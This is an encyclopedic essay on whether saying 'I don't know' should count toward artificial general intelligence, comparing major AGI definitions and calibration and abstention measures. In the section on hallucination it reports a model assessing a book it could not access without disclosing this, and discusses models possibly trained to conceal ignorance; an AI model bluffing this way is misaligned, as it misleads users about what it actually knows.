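# Admitting ignorance as a criterion for artificial general intelligence, and the difficulty of defining AGI

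## What AGI means and how admitting ignorance came into its definition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad, roughly human-level ability, unlike a "narrow" system that can only play chess or drive a car. People who use the term disagree about how broad the ability must be and which humans to compare it with. One condition they have proposed is that the system should say "I don't know" when it does not have the answer. Some writers treat this as a sign of general intelligence or a requirement for AGI, and others have recently included it in a longer list of abilities. Here, "the ignorance criterion" refers to all of these proposals.

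The criterion came to the term late. The first known definition of AGI contains nothing like it.

### From an arms-race paper to company missions

That definition comes from *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which is mostly about an arms race between states that own self-replicating factories. Gubrud added that machines able to replace human minds would raise the same dangers, with or without the factories, and he called such machines "advanced artificial general intelligence". He meant AI systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do the work wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud cared about whether a machine could replace a person in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane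 or planning a battle. His definition does not require a machine to know its own limits, though planning a battle presumably takes a good deal of that knowledge.

The phrase reached the AI field by another route. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, a blog post of August 2011, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level capabilities. Its provisional title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence", and Goertzel accepted it without much enthusiasm. He heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he described Gubrud's use of the term as "in passing".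 This slightly understates it, since Gubrud put AGI in his abstract and defined it. It is less certain when the term caught on. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says he popularised the term in 2007.

People have disagreed about what AGI means since the term was introduced. Goertzel and Pennachin could have used "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured. They disliked it because its opposite, "weak AI", was an insulting name for good chess programs, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. But Goertzel admitted that "general intelligence" was also a flawed term. He wrote that no real system will ever be totally general, and that outside abstract mathematics nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence means. Legg had co-written a paper that collects more than 70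 definitions of intelligence.

The people who adopted the term were also criticizing their own field. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term as a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. She says some researchers thought their colleagues had lost sight of the original goal of broadly capable machines and wanted to return to it. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative used to separate researchers doing meaningful work from everybody else. She points out that some of the narrow projects later helped the field advance.

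Companies then gave the term a commercial meaning. OpenAI's charter, as Scientific American quotes it, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is close to Gubrud's idea of substitution, but applied to the economy instead of the military. Meanwhile, Mitchell notes, common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to manipulate objects. They narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. By 2025 the term was widespread enough that *Generative AI in Heritage Practice* (2025), a paper about making heritage guidance more accessible, quoted OpenAI's aim that AGI "benefits all of humanity" as background. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan",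 and she thinks that neither machines nor people have general intelligence.

According to headlines in September 2026, OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or was about to. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, published that month, Musser observes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Both can be true because people use the term to mean different things.

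### Definition, test and indicator

Some of the confusion arises simply because people present a test for AGI, or evidence for it, as a definition.

A definition states what a thing is. Pregnancy, for example, is the state of carrying a developing embryo or foetus. A test is a procedure for detecting the thing, such as a pharmacy strip that reacts to a hormone in urine. The strip is sometimes wrong, but its errors do not change the definition of pregnancy. An indicator is evidence that makes the thing more probable without settling the matter. Morning sickness is an indicator of pregnancy, but food poisoning can cause the same symptom. The strength of an indicator is how often it appears when the thing is present, divided by how often it appears when the thing is absent. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. If the odds were 1 to 4 and the sign is three times as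 common when the thing is present, they become 3 to 4. A sign that is equally common either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

OpenAI's charter sentence is a definition in this sense. The "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, is a test in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. A high mark in a bar examination is an indicator. Mitchell considers it a weak one because a machine may earn the same mark as a person without being able to do the other things that person could do.

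Operationalising a definition means turning it into a procedure whose outcome competent observers would agree on. This is hard for AGI, since no one can quickly check a criterion such as "most economically valuable work". Noever and McKee (2024) started with a test instead. In *The Impossible Test*, they gave language models 675 unsolved problems and counted only "I don't know" as correct. They wrote that one motive was to sidestep the definition of AGI in favour of a practical test that would "show it when we see it". But a test's errors are errors relative to a definition. We can measure how often a pregnancy test is wrong because there is an independent way to find out who is pregnant. Without a definition of AGI, it is a matter of opinion whether a high score on the 675 problems shows anything beyond performance on those problems.

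### Sufficient, necessary, or one part

The ignorance criterion comes in three strengths, and they need different evidence.

If admitting ignorance is sufficient for AGI, then any system that does it at the right moments is an AGI. A single narrow program that declined questions at exactly the right moments would refute this claim. Noever and McKee come closest to making it, but they call an appropriate "I don't know" only a "marker of advanced reasoning" and never say that a top scorer would be an AGI.

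If admitting ignorance is necessary for AGI, then a system that cannot do it is not an AGI, whatever else it can do. *Existence and perception as the basis of AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)* (2022) states this most bluntly, making it a basic requirement that an AGI reason with three truth values, "yes", "no" and "unknown". Its example is a loaded question, whether you have stopped drinking cognac in the morning, which someone who never started cannot safely answer with "yes" or "no". The paper also proposes, as an axiom for building AGI, that making no decision is better than making a wrong one, but it argues only briefly for this design principle.

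In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) instead argue mathematically that a trustworthy AGI, meaning one that never answers incorrectly, must be able to say "I don't know". In their account, an AGI that answers every question will sometimes be wrong, much as people are, but it is still an AGI. Their argument therefore makes admitting ignorance necessary for a kind of reliability that no human has, but not for general intelligence itself.

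The mildest version treats admitting ignorance as one component of general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides general intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities and includes avoiding made-up answers in one of them, retrieving long-term memories. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), which announces a Google DeepMind framework, also lists ten abilities, including metacognition, which means monitoring one's own knowledge and thinking, and acting on what one finds. Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100% for AGI, which in effect makes each component a necessary condition. A system that invents answers therefore falls short of their definition too, but only by a few points, whereas a definition that explicitly required admitting ignorance would rule it out altogether.

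### Why it looks like a mark of intelligence

The idea is far older than computers. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates tells the court that the oracle at Delphi had declared no one wiser than he was. He found this hard to believe, so he questioned people with a reputation for wisdom. The politicians and the poets disappointed him. The craftsmen did know their trades, but because of this they thought they were wise about much else. Socrates concluded that he was slightly wiser than all of them because he did not think he knew what he did not know.

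Socrates's story is good support for admiring the admission of ignorance in a mind that is already generally intelligent, but poor support for denying general intelligence to a mind that bluffs. Socrates was ranking people by wisdom, and all of them, including the bluffers, had ordinary human intelligence. The comparison probably appeals because a chatbot that writes sound computer code and then makes up a legal precedent looks a good deal like the craftsmen.

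Another argument ties admitting ignorance to learning. *Imitation in the Imitation Game* (2019) calls "I don't know" a great answer because it invites the person asking to teach the machine, and makes this part of an account of intelligence as a product of teaching. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) applies a similar idea to research, arguing that a system that cannot recognise what it does not know has no prompt to inquire. It judged "ignorance awareness" notably absent from language models, but granted that there was little empirical evidence yet. The argument from learning seems better than the Socratic one at establishing a link with intelligence itself, since most conceptions of AGI include learning new things. But it supports noticing ignorance rather than admitting it aloud, which is useful only when someone is there to teach.

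Chatbots are known for hallucination, the presentation of plausible but false statements as fact. *Doctor Fry’s test*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a recent example. Its author bought a second-hand copy of a 1977 biography of an English headmaster, which had a print run of 2,000 and apparently no digital edition, and checked that leading models could not access the text. The author then asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, what it made of the biographer's description of the headmaster's cricketing. At every reasoning setting, the model judged the description without disclosing that it had no access to the book. At the highest setting, it called the description "slightly generous" and explained the biographer's motives. When the author added a request for epistemic humility, the model admitted that it lacked access only at the "Low" setting. At the others, it mostly just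 softened its wording, with terms such as "cautious" and "tentative". A test of one model with one question about one book cannot show how common this behaviour is, but it suggests that the problem did not disappear with the older chatbots.

### Signal, action and report

One possible explanation in the post is that the models cannot tell what they do not know. Another is that they can tell but have learned in training to conceal it. The post suggests that the difference may not matter much in practice, which is fair for someone who wants to know about the headmaster's batting. But it matters a great deal for the ignorance criterion, because an inability would be a gap in the system's intelligence, while concealment would be a fault in its honesty that left its intelligence intact.

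The phrase "admits ignorance" covers both because it conflates an internal signal, an action and a report. The signal is a state inside the system that differs depending on whether the system has the answer. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* describes one way to construct such a signal, which is to generate several answers to the same question and check whether they are consistent with each other. The action is what the system does about its uncertainty, such as declining to answer, looking the matter up or asking a question back. The report is what the system tells the user, and an honest report matches the signal.

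People can know that they are ignorant without acting on it or admitting it. A student who knows she is guessing in an examination may still write an answer, because a blank gets no marks, and then tell her friends she was certain. Conversely, a machine can report ignorance it has not detected, if its training has taught it to say "I don't know" to anything that sounds difficult. In the headmaster case, the model found facts about his cricket on the internet, but it might have searched because it lacked the book or because it searches for any question. When it later used the word "tentative", it was changing its report on request, with no sign that its detection of its own ignorance had changed. Nobody can tell these cases apart from the model's words alone, or from a test that records only the chosen answer.

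If a system receives 100 questions and declines to answer 20, declining is called abstention, and the system's coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 80%. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to its own answer being right. Calibration is how closely confidence matches outcomes, so in a well-calibrated system, about 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A system can have one without the other. If it assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so its confidence cannot help it choose which questions to decline. Psychologists use the term metacognition for both the sense of confidence and the decision to answer or decline. Metacognition does not guarantee that a system reports its confidence honestly, which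 is one reason to be careful about judging its intelligence by what it says about itself.

If a machine says "I don't know" when it should and answers when it can, how strongly does that suggest it is generally intelligent? Could a machine that never says "I don't know" still be generally intelligent?

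## The parts of a definition of AGI and how the main definitions fill them

Neither question has an answer until "generally intelligent" has a settled meaning. A common gloss, that AGI is better than the average person at cognitive tasks, does not settle it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that such a phrase hides at least three choices: which people, which tasks, and what access and effort the comparison allows. The verdict on a given system largely depends on them. Add the thing to measure, the height of the bar and the relevance of the inner process, and a definition of AGI has six things to settle:

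- What to measure. Candidates include finished work, the ability to pass for a person, and the speed of learning.
- Which tasks to include. They might be office work, all mental work, or everything a person can do, plumbing included.
- Whom to compare the system with. An average adult is a much easier rival than a professional in each field.
- Where to set the threshold. The system might have to match half of those people or all of them, on most tasks or on every one.
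- Under what conditions to compare. The system may or may not have internet access, a carefully written prompt, or a person who corrects it along the way.
- Whether the inner process counts. Either the right behaviour is enough, or it has to come about in the right way.

If a definition leaves one of these out, whoever runs the test has to decide it instead.

Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under the family that counts task performance. It failed under three others, and was undecided under the economic family for lack of evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the result is more an illustration than a finding, and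 newer systems might change some of the verdicts. But better evidence would not necessarily make the families agree, because they measure different things.

### Passing for a person

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with an "imitation game", now better known as the Turing test. A judge converses in writing and tries to work out whether the other party is a person or a machine. The judge can set any task that can be posed in text, and the machine succeeds if the judge cannot tell it from a human, regardless of how it produces its answers.

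Machines can now do this. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. According to Erika Johnson, who reported the result for the university, the judges identified the actual humans as human much less often. A machine that seems human more often than people do has presumably learned what judges expect of a person, which need not be general intelligence. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng (2026) similarly complains that programs in the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran the test, had to fake human typing errors to fool the judges, which perhaps mattered more than showing intelligence.

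A deeper objection concerns the inner process. The philosopher Tim Maudlin restates it in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. A large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible conversation, would pass the test, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. The table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin considers its size irrelevant. If an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour even in principle, then intelligence cannot simply be the behaviour. This seems right as a point about definitions, but it is a weaker objection to using behaviour as evidence of intelligence, since no real machine is such a table. Maudlin adds that an unintelligent system can manage with far less space, and cites language models as proof, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent,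 which is the question in dispute.

### Achieving goals in every environment

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, later tried to define intelligence without reference to people at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through psychologists' definitions and condensed them into one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into a formula:

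$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, $\mu$, such as chess or a game of guessing coin tosses, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1.

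$K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The environment's weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, which halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. The sum ($\Sigma$) of the weighted rewards over all environments is the agent's universal intelligence, $\Upsilon$ (upsilon).

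Legg and Hutter weight the environments because infinitely many cannot all count equally, and because they regard a preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, as part of intelligence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10. An examiner would mark 58 wrong, even though a certain fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

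The formula ranks some simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue gets a high reward at chess but almost none elsewhere, so its score is very low. A crude program that records which action has produced the most reward after each observation would score higher, because it can exploit at least some pattern in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter are unsure how well a human would score, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. They also set no threshold for AGI, so a score alone doesn't establish whether a system is one.

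Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Legg and Hutter accept this and call their formula a definition, "not a practical test". Legg and Veness (2011) set out to build such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They noted that a computer can reach the measure only in the limit, which makes building a test far from straightforward.

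The more serious problem is the phrase "shortest program". A program's length depends on the computer it runs on, so a description that is short on one computer may be long on another. Legg and Hutter call the chosen computer the reference machine. They thought the choice mattered little, because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length. For reasonable machines, they argued, this program should be short.

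That reassurance holds for measuring complexity and for prediction, but not for an agent that acts. Suppose the reference machine has a one-bit instruction for an environment with two rules: an agent that always presses the left button collects the full reward of 1, and an agent that presses anything else gets nothing from then on. This environment has a weight of one half. An agent that mindlessly presses left adds one half to its score, while an agent that first tries the right button to see what it does adds nothing. The weights of all the other environments add up to at most one half, so the agent that explores can at best tie.

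Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can bring any computable strategy's score as close to the maximum as one likes. It can also bring the score of AIXI, an idealised agent that has the highest possible score on the original machine, as close to the minimum as one likes. Hutter devised AIXI and co-wrote the 2007 definition that this result criticises. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, concludes more broadly from this result that no score can belong to the software alone. He writes success as $f_3(f_2(f_1))$, where $f_1$ is the software, $f_2$ the hardware or interpreter that runs it, and $f_3$ the world in which it succeeds or fails. Changing $f_2$ can change the outcome even if $f_1$ stays the same.

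The proof uses contrived machines, and the definition would be saved by a reference machine that everyone accepted as the natural one, but nobody has found one. Until someone does, universal intelligence still depends on a choice of tasks, because although it includes every computable environment, the reference machine determines how much each one counts.

### Learning efficiently

A formula for reward still measures what an agent achieves. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet instead defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns limited prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, since a system can get it from enough practice or from a programmer who knows the answers. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary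 in dialogue form, quotes Chollet's remark that intelligence is a process and skill is its output. The commentary praises Chollet's definition but questions whether it captures everything people mean by intelligence. In the terms of the previous section, efficient learning might be a strong indicator of intelligence without being intelligence itself.

Bennett objects to Chollet's formal measure because it too relies on Kolmogorov complexity. But Chollet also built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), that does not require calculating this complexity. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles draw only on basic notions, such as what an object is or what lies inside a shape, so language and factual knowledge do not help.

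The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) how the series developed. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of ready-made operations until one fitted. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has puzzles whose rules interact or apply in sequence, and people take about 300 seconds to solve each one instead of 30. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games without instructions. Players must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

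The Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On ARC-AGI-3 it measures efficiency by the number of moves a player needs in a game it has never seen. To beat the test, a system must match or exceed human efficiency, averaged over all the private games. This measure penalises blind trial and error, but it counts only moves that affect the game, not reasoning steps or calls to other software between moves. Leaving these out is a substantial choice about conditions, because a system could use a great deal of computing on each move and still count as efficient.

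The tests also depend on the puzzles being new to the model. The Foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. The Foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model was trained on plenty of ARC data. If so, a high score on the first two tests may partly reflect skill that a model already had.

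Pei Wang, who designed the reasoning system NARS, defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. Wang designed NARS on the assumption that it would never have enough knowledge or computing power for the problem in front of it. In Wang's view, ignorance is therefore the normal state of an intelligent system, but this short definition does not require the system to admit it.

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, adopts Wang's definition because it can apply to the whole system, including hardware. He calls system A more adaptable than system B if A can complete every task that B can, plus others. He defines an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It must plan and carry out useful experiments, learn what causes what, and balance gathering knowledge with using it. He also counts the data and energy a system needs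 to adapt, so his measure would include computing, which ARC-AGI-3 leaves out.

Bennett's comparison does not rank a machine against a scientist if each can do something the other cannot, which is very likely true of real machines and scientists. Even a machine that can do a thousand things a scientist cannot would go unranked if it failed at one thing the scientist can do. A scientist is also a demanding standard, since most people are not scientists but would count as generally intelligent under all but a few definitions.

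### Doing the work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI without reference to learning, as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compare nine definitions in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper. They like that this one disregards how a system works inside and that economic value offers a possible measure. But they doubt that economic value covers every part of intelligence, such as artistic creativity. They also object that a system earns money only once someone deploys it. A superb medical system would be just as capable if the law kept it out of hospitals.

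The charter also does not specify whether "most" refers to hours, wages or occupations, or which humans the system must outperform. Physical work seems to count, since people pay for it, but Morris and colleagues take OpenAI's closure of its robotics research in 2021 as a hint that the company did not have physical work in mind. The charter is clearer about conditions, because "highly autonomous" excludes a system that needs a person to guide it through each job.

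Morris and colleagues propose a grid of generality and performance rather than a single threshold. A system is either narrow, like a spelling checker, or general, meaning that it covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Its performance is "Emerging" if it equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, "Competent" if it matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" if it matches at least the 90th, "Exceptional" if it matches at least the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. The percentiles refer only to people who have the skill in question, so a system that writes English is compared with fluent, literate adults. A general system has to be shown capable of reaching its level on most cognitive tasks, but it doesn't have to be deployed.

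In September 2023 the paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI" and placed no system in "Competent AGI". The grid is perhaps most useful for comparing other people's definitions. Morris and colleagues think that many of these correspond to "Competent AGI", but that the one in OpenAI's charter is closer to "Exceptional AGI". Two people can therefore both use the term "AGI" when one means the 50th percentile and the other means the 99th. Rating systems with the grid is harder, because an unambiguous rating would need a standard set of tasks, which the paper does not supply.

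Ng starts from the everyday notion of AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and proposes the Turing-AGI Test. The candidate gets a computer with a web browser and Zoom for video calls, much like a remote worker without a webcam. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The candidate passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human. It does not know the job in advance. Ng considers this the main improvement on ordinary benchmarks, because developers can tune their systems to a benchmark's published questions.

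Ng is unusually specific about the conditions of his test, and the training period means that it covers learning as well as work. But he doesn't say how many jobs a machine must learn. A machine that passed as a call-centre operator would show that it can learn to take calls, but to show that it can do any intellectual task, it would have to pass for many judges with very different ideas of work, and someone would have to decide how many judges are enough.

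### The claim that AGI is already here

In a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models have general intelligence. Their definition starts with a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They ask for both breadth, meaning ability across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each domain. They do not set an exact threshold because they think any would be arbitrary. Without one, people can still recognise that humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not.

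Their evidence comes in three tiers, as Johnson summarises it. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, at the level of the Turing test. The next is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discovery, which almost no human achieves. The four authors judge that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and they think it unfair to require the third of machines when nobody requires it of people.

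Much of their case rejects proposed requirements for general intelligence. They argue that it does not require a body, because the physicist Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. They also argue that it does not require autonomy, comparing language models to an imagined oracle at Delphi that answers accurately but only when asked. In their view, slow learning does not disqualify a machine, because a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays as well as one who took a single year. They say hallucination does not disqualify it either, because people also have false memories and assert them confidently.

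If this last argument is sound, bluffing does not count against general intelligence, so admitting ignorance is not a necessary condition for it. One reader at Daily Nous objected that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her answers may be weak, and her mistakes would probably turn up there, whereas a language model's mistakes are unpredictable. His objection seems fair as far as it goes. People and machines may both make things up, but they could still differ in how well they detect when they are doing it, and the comparison with human memory does not address this difference.

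In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues that the definition is circular, because a "cognitive task" is often just a task that takes intelligence. He also finds it too broad, because mere imitation could satisfy it. Meeting such a definition cannot prove that a machine is intelligent, just as finding a yellow metal cannot prove that a miner has found gold and not pyrite. Finally, he thinks the definition mistakes the effects of intelligence for intelligence itself. Water is clear, but its chemical composition is what makes it water. Similarly, in his view, mathematics and science result from intelligence, which consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another.

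Chen and colleagues weaken the charge of circularity by going on to name domains such as mathematics, where anyone can check a machine's work without first defining "cognitive". The other two charges concern the inner process. Feser believes that computers can only simulate intelligence, just as a stage magician can only simulate magic, because neither uses methods that could produce the real thing. He presents this as a conceptual point, not a rival explanation of the evidence, so no achievement by a computer could change his mind. But the analogy assumes that ordinary physical processes cannot produce intelligence, just as they cannot produce magic. His opponents deny this, and the analogy gives them no reason to accept it. He argues for his view more fully in his book *Immortal Souls*.

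In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to functionalism, which he describes as the assumption that anything that consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. He writes that a model that passes a bar exam behaves as if it knew the law, but that concluding it does know the law takes a further step. He also argues that treating a model's text as proof of thought is circular, because engineers build language models to produce text that reads like the work of a thinking person.

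This is a good objection to the Turing test, which relies entirely on the judge's impression. It works less well when something else decides the result. Salvaggio grants that code either runs or does not, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. The same goes for an olympiad problem with a checkable proof, which belongs to the expert tier of the *Nature* argument. He still considers such a machine useful but not intelligent, though that dispute is mostly about which word to use.

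Other critics accuse the four authors of changing the subject. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) points out that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term with its own history. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, finds it odd that they define AGI by what humans can do but dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that people have since weakened it to success on benchmarks. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident verdicts even when the uncertainty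 was stated in the material itself.

The historical part of this complaint is only half right. Legg and Hutter did put a wide range of environments at the centre of their definition, but Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat economic definitions as a recent departure, when Gubrud's was already about replacing people. Their point about benchmarks does not depend on the history. A system may do well on familiar tests and badly on only slightly different tasks, and under a definition that requires breadth, this should count against the system.

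### How the definitions class one system

A hypothetical system does remote office work, such as drafting contracts, auditing accounts and running meetings, better than most professionals and without supervision. It can use any document it receives, but it has learned no new skill since its training ended, and instruction, practice and feedback do not improve it. It cannot control a robot.

This system, which does not learn at all, would probably pass Turing's test, at least with a judge who sticks to ordinary conversation. A cunning judge might make it fail by trying to teach it a newly invented card game. Chen and colleagues would probably call the system generally intelligent too, if its abilities extend to science and creative work, because they require neither a body nor fast learning. But the chess master in their example did learn, though slowly. Learning a new game is surely a cognitive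 task that humans can do, so Chen and colleagues would have to read "almost all" loosely to include this system.

The system is not an AGI under Chollet's definition, because its skills all come from past training and it cannot acquire new ones. It also fails Wang's and Bennett's definitions, because it does not adapt, and a scientist who could learn nothing from an experiment would be no use. Legg and Hutter's scale gives it a score but has no cutoff for AGI. The score is likely to be low, because few of the environments in the sum resemble an office, and the crude table-keeping program would outperform it in many of the others.

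Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, so the system's lack of a robot arm does not count against it, but its inability to learn does. Although it performs at "Expert" level or above on a wide range of work, it does not qualify as general, so it does not fit neatly into either of their two columns. It would also lose points under the psychometric definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, because it stores no new memories. In Ng's test the result depends on the judge, because the system passes if the judge picks a job it already knows and fails if the training period covers anything really new.

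Whether the system meets the definition in OpenAI's charter depends on how work is counted. If only work at a computer counts, the system may well qualify, at least until the jobs change and it cannot keep up. If cooking, nursing and construction also count, each weighted by the wages people earn for it, the answer would require adding up those wages. Feser would say the system is not AGI, even if it could learn and had a robot body.

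The table compares the definitions part by part and gives their verdicts on the office system.

| Definition | What it measures | Tasks | Comparison and threshold | Conditions | Does the inner process count? | Office system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Passing for a person | Written conversation | A human; the judge cannot tell them apart | Text only | No | Probably passes |
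| Universal intelligence | Expected reward | All computable environments, simple ones weighted most | None | A chosen reference machine | No | Low score, no verdict |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Efficiency of learning | Any skill a human can acquire | Humans; equal efficiency | New tasks; ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves | No, but past training does | Not AGI |
| Adaptation with limited resources | Range of tasks a system can adapt to | Open-ended, including experiments | A human scientist; at least as general | Limited data and energy | No, but hardware does | Not AGI |
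| OpenAI's charter | Performance at work | Most economically valuable work | Humans, unspecified; better than them | High autonomy | No | Depends on how one counts work |
| Levels of AGI | Performance and generality | Most non-physical tasks, including learning | Skilled adults; 50th percentile for "Competent" | Deployment not necessary | No | Not AGI |
| Turing-AGI Test | Performance in a job | Whatever job the judge devises | A skilled professional; equally good | Several days, internet, training and feedback | No | Depends on the job |
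| *Nature* commentary | Breadth and depth of ability | Almost all cognitive tasks | Individual humans; no exact threshold | No body or autonomy necessary | No | Probably AGI |
| Capacity for abstract thought | Forming concepts and reasoning with them | None in particular | None | None | Yes | Not AGI |

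## How calibration and abstention are defined and scored

None of these definitions includes a way to test whether a system admits ignorance when it should. Counting how often it says "I don't know" doesn't work, because a program that said nothing else would score highest. The test has to consider which questions the system declines and whether it would have got them wrong. Statisticians were working on this problem long before language models existed, mostly for weather forecasts and machines that read printed characters.

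Two made-up systems, A and B, show how the measures differ. Each takes a test of 100 questions and gets 60 right, so both have an accuracy (the share of all questions they get right) of 60%. A reports 60% confidence on every question. B reports 90% on 60 questions, of which it gets 54 right, and 15% on the other 40, of which it gets 6 right. B is more useful because its confidence helps the user decide which answers to trust.

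### Calibration, discrimination and coverage

A system is perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence $p$ that it reports,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) credits this strict version to the statistician A. P. Dawid. A weaker requirement, that average confidence match the overall share of right answers, would let a system be much too confident on some questions and not nearly confident enough on others. A meets the strict requirement at its only confidence level, and B meets it at both of its levels, since 54 of 60 is 90% and 6 of 40 is 15%.

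A common measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. For A, every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. For B it is 0.875. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a system that reported 2% on all its right answers and 1% on all its wrong ones would have a perfect AUROC of 1 despite terrible calibration.

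Discrimination becomes useful once a system can decline. In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, a survey, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) describe the usual arrangement, in which the system answers only if its confidence exceeds a cutoff. Two figures then describe the result:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{questions answered}}{\text{all questions}} \qquad \text{accuracy on answered questions} = \frac{\text{right answers}}{\text{questions answered}}$$

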